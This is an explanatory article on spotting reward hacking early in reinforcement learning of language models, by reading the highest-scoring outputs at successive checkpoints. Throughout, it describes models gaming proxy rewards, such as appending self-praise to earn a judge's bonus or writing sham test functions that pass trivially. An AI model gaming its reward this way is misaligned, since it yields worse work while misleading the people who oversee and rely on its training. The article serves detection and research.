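# Tracking the highest-reward outputs across training checkpoints as an early warning of reward hacking

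## What is tracked, and what counts as an early warning?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output in response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives that output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy, or one full attempt at a task that takes many actions, such as repairing a program. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at a given training step, so a team can still sample from the model as it was at step 200 when training has reached step 900.

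The score is the weak point. What developers want (a faithful summary, a program that works, sound medical advice) is usually too expensive to measure for every rollout, so they train on a cheaper stand-in, the proxy reward. It can come from automated tests, from a language model acting as judge with a written list of criteria, or from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a person would prefer. In an early example of the reward-model approach, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four outputs, fitted a reward model to those choices, and then trained the policy to maximise

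R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward model's score (the proxy reward), π is the policy, and ρ is the model before reinforcement learning. The subtracted term grows when the policy makes an output much more probable than ρ did. Its average over the policy's outputs is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from ρ's. The term keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful, but it does not correct mistakes in r.

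A gold metric is a more trusted and usually more expensive measure of what the developers want, and they don't train on it. It can be careful human ratings or tests kept out of the training process. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a synthetic gold metric because its experiments needed many measurements. The researchers treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and optimised against the smaller models.

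Outside such a setup, the gold metric is itself a proxy and can fail. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, paid labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, although the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and they suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The labellers' choices had also shaped the reward, so their approval was not an independent check on it.

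*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a training environment built with a known fault in its proxy reward. One language-model judge scores each answer against the criteria on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge adds a bonus (0.5 in the main experiments) whenever it detects one particular irrelevant feature. In one version the feature is self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer fully meets the user's needs. An answer worth 0.6 then scores 1.1 if it ends by praising itself, while a flawless answer without self-praise scores 1.0. Self-praise is a shortcut, meaning a specific, recognisable trick that raises the proxy reward without improving the work. Reward hacking is the general term for earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

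### The review cycle

Tracking top-scored outputs is a way to look for shortcuts during training. At intervals, the team samples several outputs from the latest checkpoint for every prompt in a fixed set. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the outputs comes from the policy or from chance. The team scores the outputs with the proxy reward used in training, ranks them, and reads the ones at the top. Reviewers then compare these with the top-scored outputs of earlier checkpoints and look for anything that has become more common, such as a phrase, a layout, a closing line, or a suspicious way of handling tests. They record each shortcut they find and its prevalence, which is the share of a stated group of outputs that shows it. The team then decides whether to continue training, investigate further, or stop.

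Outputs need to be compared across checkpoints because a single self-congratulatory answer proves very little. Some people write that way, and the starting model learned from people. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar routine to human auditors: finding a candidate shortcut, measuring its prevalence at widely spaced checkpoints, locating the stretch where it rises, and reading more densely there. In their view, a convincing report shows an early baseline where the shortcut is weak or absent, a sharp rise, and later outputs in which it still earns reward. The advice is sensible, but they drew it from four records of searches by a language-model agent and did not test it with human auditors. In one of the four searches, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and placed the start of hacking at step 631, whereas the reference onset was step 116.

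### Where the habit came from

Researchers have read their models' outputs since the early work on learning from human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues routinely labelled results themselves to check how a model was doing, because they did not fully trust the paid labels. In one run, a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy stayed fluent while learning to write whatever labellers would rate worst. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even for innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run was over. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers can pull to halt production, so that any labeller could stop a bad run.

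A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used scores to select outputs for people to look at. They sampled between 8 and 512 summaries of the same post and sent the one with the highest reward-model score to labellers. They did this to collect training labels and, in a related experiment, to see how hard one can optimise a scoring method before quality drops. They also printed summaries from a policy that they had deliberately over-optimised. The damage is easy to see, because many of these summaries follow one template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable compromise, and most end in a plea such as "pls halp".

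Neither paper describes reading the top-scored outputs from successive checkpoints. The parts of this method existed by 2020, but separately and for other purposes.

### First appearance, onset and peak

"When did the hacking start?" can refer to three different events, and people mix them up easily.

The first appearance of a shortcut is the earliest checkpoint at which any output shows it. Which checkpoint reviewers identify depends heavily on how many outputs they read. If one output in a thousand contains the shortcut, a sample of 100 will miss it about nine times out of ten. The shortcut may also predate the training run. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the words that earned the bonus already appeared in ordinary answers before the model began using them consistently.

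The onset of hacking is the training step at which the shortcut has become common enough to count as the policy's usual behavior. The threshold for "common enough" is a convention that varies among researchers.

The peak of the gold metric is the step at which real quality is highest, before it declines. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score typically rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Researchers can identify the peak only some time after it has passed, and only if they measured the gold metric throughout the run. Some runs have no clear peak because quality levels off instead of falling.

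First appearance can't come after onset, but the gold metric can peak before or after onset. A policy can get better at both the task and cheating at the same time, and the gold metric keeps rising as long as the real improvement is larger.

### Two published definitions of onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, study how to predict onset before a run begins, and they use the simplest rule available. If H(t) is the fraction of sampled rollouts that hack at step t, then onset is

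t50 = the first t at which H(t) ≥ 0.5

If a run never reaches half, its onset, t50, is set to its final step. t50 also depends on what counts as a hack. In one of Deng and colleagues' two coding environments, the model can write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. A rollout counts as a hack if that function is a sham, such as one that would pass a placeholder program returning 0, even if the submitted program also passes the real tests. A run can therefore reach t50 while much of its code still works. Because t50 varies between repeated runs of the same training recipe, they treat it as a distribution rather than a single value.

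Wang and colleagues use two measures to date the onset of reward hacking in CHERRL. The reward gap is the average proxy reward minus the average score from the clean judge, which lacks the bonus. Shortcut prevalence is the share of high-scoring outputs (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that contain the shortcut. They smooth both measures over five steps and take the first step at which both reach their thresholds. Because no pair of thresholds is obviously right, they try twelve, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The most common step becomes the reference onset (the earlier one in a tie), and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it. The choice of thresholds hardly matters for one run, where the interval is steps 91 to 95, but for another the interval is 301 to 443, which makes any single onset step close to arbitrary.

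The two rules can be compared by converting the gap into a share of outputs. With the bonus at 0.5, as in the main CHERRL experiments, the gap is half the share of outputs that earned it. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all outputs earned the bonus, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. The CHERRL rule therefore marks onset when about one output in five is a reward hack, whereas t50 marks the point where one in two is. On the same run, the CHERRL rule should nearly always give the earlier date.

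The gap is probably also the slower of the CHERRL onset's two conditions to be met. A plain answer needs 0.99 from the clean judge to enter the high-scoring group, but one that takes the bonus needs only 0.49, so the shortcut should become common in that group before it is common overall. If so, a reviewer who reads only top-scored outputs could spot it before the onset.

CHERRL's general description of reward hacking also doesn't match its onset rule. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as the biased part of the score rising while true quality stays flat or falls. Their onset rule doesn't check the direction of the clean score, so a run can pass its onset while the clean score is still rising.

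Both rules also require knowing the shortcut in advance, because someone has to write the detector that counts its uses. The rules are therefore useful for grading a warning afterwards, but reviewers of an ordinary run have no detector for a shortcut that nobody has noticed yet.

### Lead time

Lead time is the number of training steps between a warning and the fall of the gold metric:

lead time = (step of the gold peak) − (step of the warning)

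The number is positive if the warning came before quality began to fall and negative if it came after. In the invented run below, as in CHERRL, the proxy reward equals the gold metric plus half the share of outputs with the shortcut.

| Step | Gold metric | Proxy reward | Shortcut, all outputs | Shortcut, top-scored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2% | 5% |
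| 200 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 8% | 25% |
| 300 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 20% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 34% | 75% |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 46% | 90% |
| 600 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 60% | 95% |
| 700 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 76% | 98% |

The same warning in the same run can be early or late, depending on the event it is measured against. Suppose the reviewers raise a warning at step 400. The gold metric peaks at step 500, so the lead time is 100 steps. The t50 rule puts the start of hacking at step 600, which makes the warning 200 steps early. Without smoothing, the CHERRL rule puts onset at step 300 for eight of the twelve threshold pairs and at step 400 for the other four. The warning is then 100 steps late against the reference date, though still just inside the interval. It is 300 steps late against the first appearance at step 100.

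A claim that some method "warned 200 steps early" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event the warning preceded. The fall of the gold metric is the most useful reference for a developer, because from then on further training makes the product worse. It is also the hardest to locate. The gold values at steps 400 and 500 differ by 0.01, and an average over a couple of hundred ratings can easily be off by twice that. If the true peak was at step 400, the lead time was zero. Even a real lead of 100 steps helps only if the reviewers can finish reading and somebody can act before those steps are over.

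## Why would the top outputs change before the averages do?

In the invented run above, half of the top-scored outputs showed the shortcut at step 300, compared with only a fifth of all outputs. We should expect a gap like this because of how reinforcement learning changes a policy's probabilities.

### How training reweights outputs

Ziegler and colleagues' objective, the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best policy is

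π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π* back in. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match, so nothing beats π*. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, start from this formula to study methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

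We write η for 1/β. At η = 0 the policy is the starting one, and as η grows the reward counts for more. We can picture a training run as a gradual increase in η, with the policy at each moment roughly proportional to π₀ · exp(ηr). This is exact if every step multiplies each output's probability by exp(εr) and rescales, in which case T steps give η = εT. Real algorithms follow this path only loosely, but it is a good first approximation.

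Under this rule, each unit of η multiplies an output's probability by e (about 2.7) relative to an output that scores one point lower. The outputs that score highest now grow in probability by the largest factor, so they are a crude sample of what the policy will write later.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the honest average. Suppose also that one output in 100 contains a shortcut that adds 1.5 to its score.

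An output needs a score of about 2.4 to reach the top 1%. About 0.8% of honest outputs score that high, compared with 18% of outputs with the shortcut, because the rest of their answer needs to be worth only 0.9. Outputs with the shortcut therefore make up about 18% of the top 1%, but only 1% of all outputs.

A rare hack barely moves the average reward. If one output in 100 gains 1.5 standard deviations of reward, the mean rises by 0.015 standard deviations. To detect a shift that small between two checkpoints, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, a team would need about 70,000 scored outputs from each one.

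A reviewer who reads 20 outputs from the top 1% has about a 98% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once, compared with 18% for 20 random outputs. Seeing it once may not be enough, because a single odd closing line is easy to overlook. The chance of seeing it three or more times, which is when people start to notice a pattern, is about 74% in the top sample and 0.1% in the random one.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the top-scored outputs, because the team has to generate and score 2,000 outputs to have 20 in its top 1%. That usually takes little effort compared with having a person read them, but it still uses compute. Ranking is most useful when the team doesn't yet know what to look for. If it already knew the shortcut and had a reliable detector, it could run the detector on all 2,000 outputs and count about 20 cases.

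The next table shows the same example as η increases. Reweighting raises the honest scores by η, leaves the shortcut's advantage at 1.5, and multiplies the odds of the shortcut by exp(1.5η).

| η | Mean score | Part of the mean due to the shortcut | Shortcut, all outputs | Shortcut, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1% | 18% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 4% | 57% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 17% | 92% |
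| 3 | 3.71 | 0.71 | 48% | 99% |
| 4 | 5.20 | 1.20 | 80% | over 99% |

The shortcut reaches half of all outputs when exp(1.5η) = 99, at η of about 3.1, but it is already in most of the top 1% by η = 1. By then the mean score has risen by about 1.05, and only 0.05 of that comes from the shortcut. Someone watching the average proxy reward would conclude, mostly correctly, that the run is going well.

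The later rows are unrealistic because actual scores have a ceiling and no policy can keep finding better honest answers forever. The results also depend on the size of the bonus. If the shortcut added only 0.5, it would make up about 3% of the top 1%, and 20 outputs from that group would include a case only about half the time. But such a weak shortcut would also spread slowly, reaching half of all outputs at an η of about 9.

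### The same argument as a covariance

The worked example depends on a normal distribution, but the underlying argument does not. Let s be any measurable trait of an output, for instance 1 if it contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't. Under exponential reweighting, the average of s changes at the rate

d(average of s)/dη = Cov(r, s)

where the covariance is over the current policy's outputs. A trait becomes more common when outputs that have it score above average, and less common when they score below. In the example the covariance is 1.5 · p(1 − p), where p is the shortcut's prevalence. That comes to about 0.015 at p = 1% and 0.375 at p = 50%, so the shortcut spreads 25 times faster at half than at one in a hundred. An average over all outputs will look flat for a long time and then move quickly.

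Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general version that holds for any update, not only an exponential one. Let ω be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in average s = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω · Δs)

This is the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The first term is selection, the shift of probability towards outputs with the trait. The second term is the change in the same output's trait score between checkpoints. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the output's text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it.

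Keeping only the top 1% of outputs is also a reweighting, with ω = 100 for the outputs kept and 0 for the others. In the worked example, the selection term is then 17 percentage points, the increase from 1% to 18%. Reading the top-scored outputs therefore shows the population after one round of very strong selection, while training applies many rounds of weak selection.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in three settings. The first was a small simulation with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. Reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how common a separate trait was among high-quality answers. They trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training made the trait more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation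 was negative, even though the trait itself did not affect reward.

The second experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no effect on its answers. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, so copying it cannot covary with reward. The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

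The third experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 training steps on grade-school maths problems. The estimated changes in these features from one step to the next correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally rose, but they levelled off after three to five steps while accuracy kept improving.

These close fits are weaker evidence than they look, because the Price equation is an identity and would always hold if the measurements were perfect. The experiments do show that a few thousand sampled outputs or fewer are enough to estimate its terms. Computing ω also requires the next checkpoint, so the equation accounts for a change after it has happened, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* says that the biologist Richard Lewontin was apparently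 the first to notice that the equation alone cannot project a model forward in time, because the next step's covariance depends on further quantities that the equation does not supply. Forecasting from the top-scored outputs therefore also requires assuming that what earns reward now will keep earning it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a second framework with the same aim. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers developed it because qualitative arguments dominate the discussion of how traits spread, and measurements would let people compare and test those arguments. They report checking it across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

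### A rising trait can be harmless

Ranking outputs by reward cannot distinguish a feature that exploits a flaw in the scorer from one that accompanies good work. In a variant of the worked example, one output in 100 uses numbered steps, which earn no bonus. The outputs that use them are better by 1.5 standard deviations because the policy tends to number its steps when it has a clear plan. Every figure is the same as in the original example. Numbered steps make up 18% of the top 1%, and under the same reweighting they reach half of all outputs at η of about 3.1.

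Soubki and colleagues call the second kind a hitchhiker trait. They compare it with the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness alone, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Their simulation is a clear example because the trait has no effect on reward. The arithmetic experiment is a less clear example because copying a suggestion that is right half the time is a decent strategy for a model that can't do the sum, so the habit was earning reward as well as accompanying it.

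An intervention can show whether a high score comes from a suspicious feature or from a better answer. Soubki and colleagues describe a field study of widowbirds in which a researcher shortened some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success, which showed that the tail itself attracted females. A reviewer can similarly delete the suspicious feature from an output, leave the rest unchanged and score it again. If the score drops by 1.5, for example, and the answer is no worse, the feature was raising the score without improving the answer. A change in the top outputs is a reason to run this test, but does not by itself show reward hacking.

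Harmless changes also make the top outputs harder to review. Early in training, a policy improves at many things at once, and every habit that comes with those improvements will show up in the highest-reward outputs. Most of the changes reviewers see in the first checkpoints will therefore probably be harmless.

### Best-of-n sampling as a look ahead

The simplest way to select top-scored outputs is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs for a prompt, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries. It doesn't change the model, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution, and one can calculate how far it is from the original.

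Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best the policy can do. If no two outputs tie, the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the winner's average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which works out to

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 32, this is 2.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Going from 32 to 1,000 samples adds only about 3.4 nats.

The formula can badly overstate the movement when outputs repeat or tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. If a policy has only two equally likely answers to a prompt, selection can at most pick the better one every time. After a handful of samples it nearly always does, so drawing more changes little.

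In the worked example, about 9% of best-of-32 winners show the shortcut. A reviewer who reads one winner for each of 20 prompts has an 86% chance of seeing it, and the team needs to generate only 640 outputs instead of 2,000. As a forecast, though, best-of-32 is somewhat mild, because an exponentially reweighted policy that has moved the same 2.5 nats would show the shortcut about twice as often. An output wins best-of-32 by scoring higher than the other 31 by any margin, whereas exponential reweighting keeps increasing an output's weight as its score rises.

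We also can't convert 2.5 nats into a number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the current policy, whereas each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. They found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score. It is therefore sensible to match best-of-n to training by score. If today's best-of-32 winners average 0.8, they roughly preview the policy at the step where its ordinary outputs average 0.8.

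Best-of-n was an imperfect preview of reinforcement learning even in their experiments. At first, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n did, and later it reached a higher gold peak. Best-of-n is also limited to what the current checkpoint writes, and training can arrive at outputs that this checkpoint would produce once in a billion attempts, which is too rare for any practical n to find. That is a reason to repeat the sampling at every new checkpoint rather than take one very large sample at the start.

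For another kind of preview, Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts and weighted each output in proportion to exp(βr̂), where r̂ is the proxy reward and β plays the role of η. A team could do the same with its own saved outputs and measure the weighted prevalence of a suspected shortcut. This works only for small η, because a few outputs soon carry most of the weight as η grows. If scores are normal, the effective sample size is the actual number of outputs times exp(−η²). For 8,192 outputs, that is about 3,000 at η = 1, 150 at η = 2, and 1 at η = 3.

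### What happens to real quality

Whether any of this gives an early warning depends on when the gold metric turns. Gao and colleagues measured that in 2022 with GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, and their curves are still the usual starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

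reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for n up to 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

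The best-of-n curve is very flat at the top, which helps explain why the peak is so hard to locate. When the KL divergence is 44% above its value at the peak, the policy has lost only 4% of its gain. Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

Larger reward models and more preference data produced better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. More surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty also unexpectedly did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

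Gao and colleagues analyze the case where the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise. If both are normal with equal variance, then on average half of an output's lead over the mean is noise. The top-scored outputs have the largest leads, so they also tend to have the largest errors, and a reviewer should expect some of them to be overrated even when nothing is wrong. But this kind of noise can't make quality fall, because a higher proxy score would still mean a better output on average. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, so the errors in their proxies must have been of some other kind. One candidate is a repeated feature that the scorer overvalues, which is why repetition across the top outputs is stronger evidence of reward hacking than one bad answer with a high score.

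Rafailov and colleagues later found similar curves when they trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct alignment methods and taking GPT-4's preferences as the gold metric. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Under loose KL constraints, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, so a first review at the halfway point of such a run would come too late.

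Direct alignment methods also provide a weaker basis for ranking outputs. Their implicit reward is based on how much more probable an output has become since the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues found little relationship between how accurately this reward predicts preferences and the quality of the trained model, so the outputs it ranks highest may not show where training is heading.

The 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues asks how much optimisation a reward model can support given the data behind it. In their theoretical model, the greatest possible gain in true quality is approximately proportional to

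√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Extra divergence helps only until K reaches about ln M. After that, more optimisation risks chasing the reward model's mistakes.

They tested the data half of this law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold metric and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √ln M and plain ln M explained the variation in peak quality about equally well (99.2% and 99.0%), while growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse. With either logarithmic fit, returns on data diminish quickly. √ln M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 when the data grows 500-fold. Adding comparisons slowly moves the gold peak later, so a team with a small preference dataset should start reading outputs early. All of these tests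 used best-of-n or reweighting on stored outputs. The researchers leave policy training to future work, so the law has not yet been tested in the setting where checkpoints matter.

### When the argument fails

The argument only works if the scores distinguish outputs from one another. With a pass/fail reward, half of all outputs may tie for the top score, and in GRPO a group whose outputs all score the same contributes nothing to the update.

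The early warning also requires a policy that already produces the shortcut occasionally. In Soubki and colleagues' simulation, a trait that none of the possible answers had could not become more common, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Very rare shortcuts are nearly as hard to detect. If the prevalence in the worked example is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the shortcut makes up just 0.2% of the top 1%, so 20 top outputs would include a case about 4% of the time. The shortcut still reaches half of all outputs at η of about 6 instead of 3, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Finding no shortcut in the top outputs today is therefore weak evidence about what they will look like much later in the run.

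Real algorithms may amplify rare behaviour more slowly than exp(ηr) implies. In the update rule that Soubki and colleagues used for their simulation, an output's log-odds move on average in proportion to its current probability, since the algorithm can reinforce only what it samples. A common output that earns reward therefore gains log-odds faster than a rare one that earns the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this rich-get-richer dynamics. The effect is weaker in a neural network, because outputs that share a feature also share parameters, so reinforcing one makes the others more likely.

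Variety in the training tasks can have the opposite effect. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study reward-seeking reasoning, in which an AI model works out what will score well and does that. In the toy model, such reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. If the toy model is right, how common a general-purpose trick is at first is a poor guide to how common it will become.

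Finally, the shortcut has to score higher than the honest outputs it is ranked against. CHERRL's large bonus guarantees this, but many real shortcuts are fallbacks for tasks the policy can't do. Suppose that on hard prompts an honest attempt scores 0 and a trick scores 0.6, while on easy prompts honest answers score 1. Training will make the trick more common on the hard prompts, but the trick will never appear near the top of a ranking that pools all the prompts. It will appear at the top of each hard prompt's own ranking, and the reweighting formula also applies to each prompt separately.

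A trick's reward advantage can also disappear during the run. If the policy learns to solve the hard prompts honestly and scores 1 on them, a trick worth 0.6 drops down the ranking and training begins to remove it. Reviewers could therefore correctly identify the trick in the top outputs early in the run and still be wrong to predict that it would dominate later outputs.

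## How are the prompts, samples and comparisons set up?

Whether a reviewer ever sees a trick like that depends on how the team sets up the comparison. The team should make most choices about prompts, sampling and scoring before training starts and keep them fixed, because a later change to any of them can look just like a change in the policy.

### Choosing the prompts

A good prompt set includes both training prompts and prompts that the policy never trains on. A shortcut first earns reward on training prompts, and some shortcuts work only there, such as memorising an answer that one faulty test accepts. Held-out prompts show whether the policy also uses a shortcut on tasks it didn't train on. The team should split the prompts by underlying task so that two wordings of one problem don't end up on both sides. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and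 Huang (2026) split their programming tasks by problem ID and gave every checkpoint the same diagnostic set.

The prompts also need to cover every source of reward in the run. Automated tests, language-model judges and reward models make different mistakes, so 60 coding prompts would not show that a judge favours flattery.

Prompts should range from easy to hard, since many shortcuts are fallbacks for tasks the policy can't do. The starting model's scores can be used to estimate difficulty with little compute. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the average reward of ten samples per prompt, because averages over twenty had nearly the same distribution. When the researchers sorted prompts into quarters by this measure, the result agreed with GPT-4o's difficulty labels in more than 85% of cases. A low average can also mean that the scorer gives low rewards on a prompt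 for some irrelevant reason, so it helps to read the "hard" prompts before settling on them.

Adding prompts is often more useful than taking more samples per prompt, because a flaw may affect only one task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories (complete records of an agent's actions). The audit confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task. If one task in a pool of 1,000 has such a flaw, a random set of 60 includes it only 6% of the time, and taking more samples from the other tasks won't reveal it.

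### How many samples, and which settings to freeze

Reading the best of 32 outputs takes a reviewer no longer than reading the best of 8, so the number of samples depends mainly on the computing budget. Keeping the number constant matters more than its size. In the worked example above, the shortcut appears in about 4% of best-of-8 winners, 9% of best-of-32 winners and 13% of best-of-64 winners. A team that switched from 32 samples to 64 halfway through a run would see the shortcut in about 40% more winners even if the policy hadn't changed.

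The team should sample at the same temperature as training. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each word, and a low setting hides the rare outputs that an early warning depends on. The team should also keep the system prompt, any cut-off on unlikely words, and the length limit the same at every checkpoint. Even with a fixed limit, if outputs get longer during training, more of them will be cut off, and their scores will change for a reason unrelated to reward hacking.

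For agents, the tools, files and permitted number of steps have to stay the same too. Internet access is harder to keep constant. In the training that *Occamy-1.0* describes, agents could find the source dataset and its reference answers on Hugging Face or other public sites. These sites can change between two checkpoints, so a task with live web access can change even if its prompt doesn't. Giving agents a stored copy of the relevant pages instead would prevent this.

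### Picking the top outputs

With 60 prompts and 32 samples per prompt, each checkpoint produces 1,920 outputs. A team that can read about 60 of them might choose the highest-reward output for each prompt, the top 3% overall, or everything above a fixed score.

If reviewers read the top 3% of outputs overall, a few easy prompts can supply most of what they read. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that 0.34 to 0.64 of the variation in six open reward models' scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt, on a collection where human ratings showed almost no difference between prompts. If the share is 0.5 and scores are normally distributed, the six highest-scoring prompts, a tenth of the set, supply about 40 of the top 60 outputs, and the lower-scoring half of the prompts supplies one.

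Subtracting each prompt's average score before ranking removes this effect. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did something similar, using averages from a separate set of answers, the top 30% became less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because some of the differences between prompts had been real. That is a serious drawback for selecting training data, which was their intended use, but it matters much less to a reviewer who is looking for shortcuts rather than the best answers.

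A fixed score has a different problem because the group above it grows as the policy improves. The next table shows this for the worked example, with the fixed score set at 2.4, the level that the top 1% reached at the start.

| η | Outputs above 2.4 | Shortcut, outputs above 2.4 | Shortcut, top 1% | Shortcut, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 18% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 57% | 4% |
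| 2 | 43% | 34% | 92% | 17% |
| 3 | 85% | 55% | 99% | 48% |

By η = 3, the fixed-score group contains most of the policy's outputs, so the shortcut is barely more common in that group than in all outputs. Something similar happens in real runs. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open training system, reports that the number of prompts on which every sample was correct kept increasing during training.

The same score threshold can also keep a larger share of answers on one set of prompts than on another. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold that kept 30% of the answers on half of their prompts. For five of the models, that threshold kept 26 to 35% on the other half, but 46 to 60% on a different collection of prompts.

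In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues measure shortcut prevalence among outputs that score at least 0.99, a threshold they keep fixed throughout training. If fewer than 20 outputs reach it at a training step, they leave the prevalence for that step undefined. They then smooth the results by averaging the defined values over a five-step window centered on each step. The minimum of 20 removes the noisiest estimates, but a prevalence of 20% measured on 20 outputs still has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Averaging five such steps reduces the standard error to 4 points.

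This rule works well for dating an onset after the run is over. A team following a live run can't use it unchanged, because the average needs results from two later steps. Early in training on a hard task, there may also be too few outputs above 0.99 to compute a value. The five-point average suits a team that samples every 100 steps poorly, because it would blend results from across 400 steps of training.

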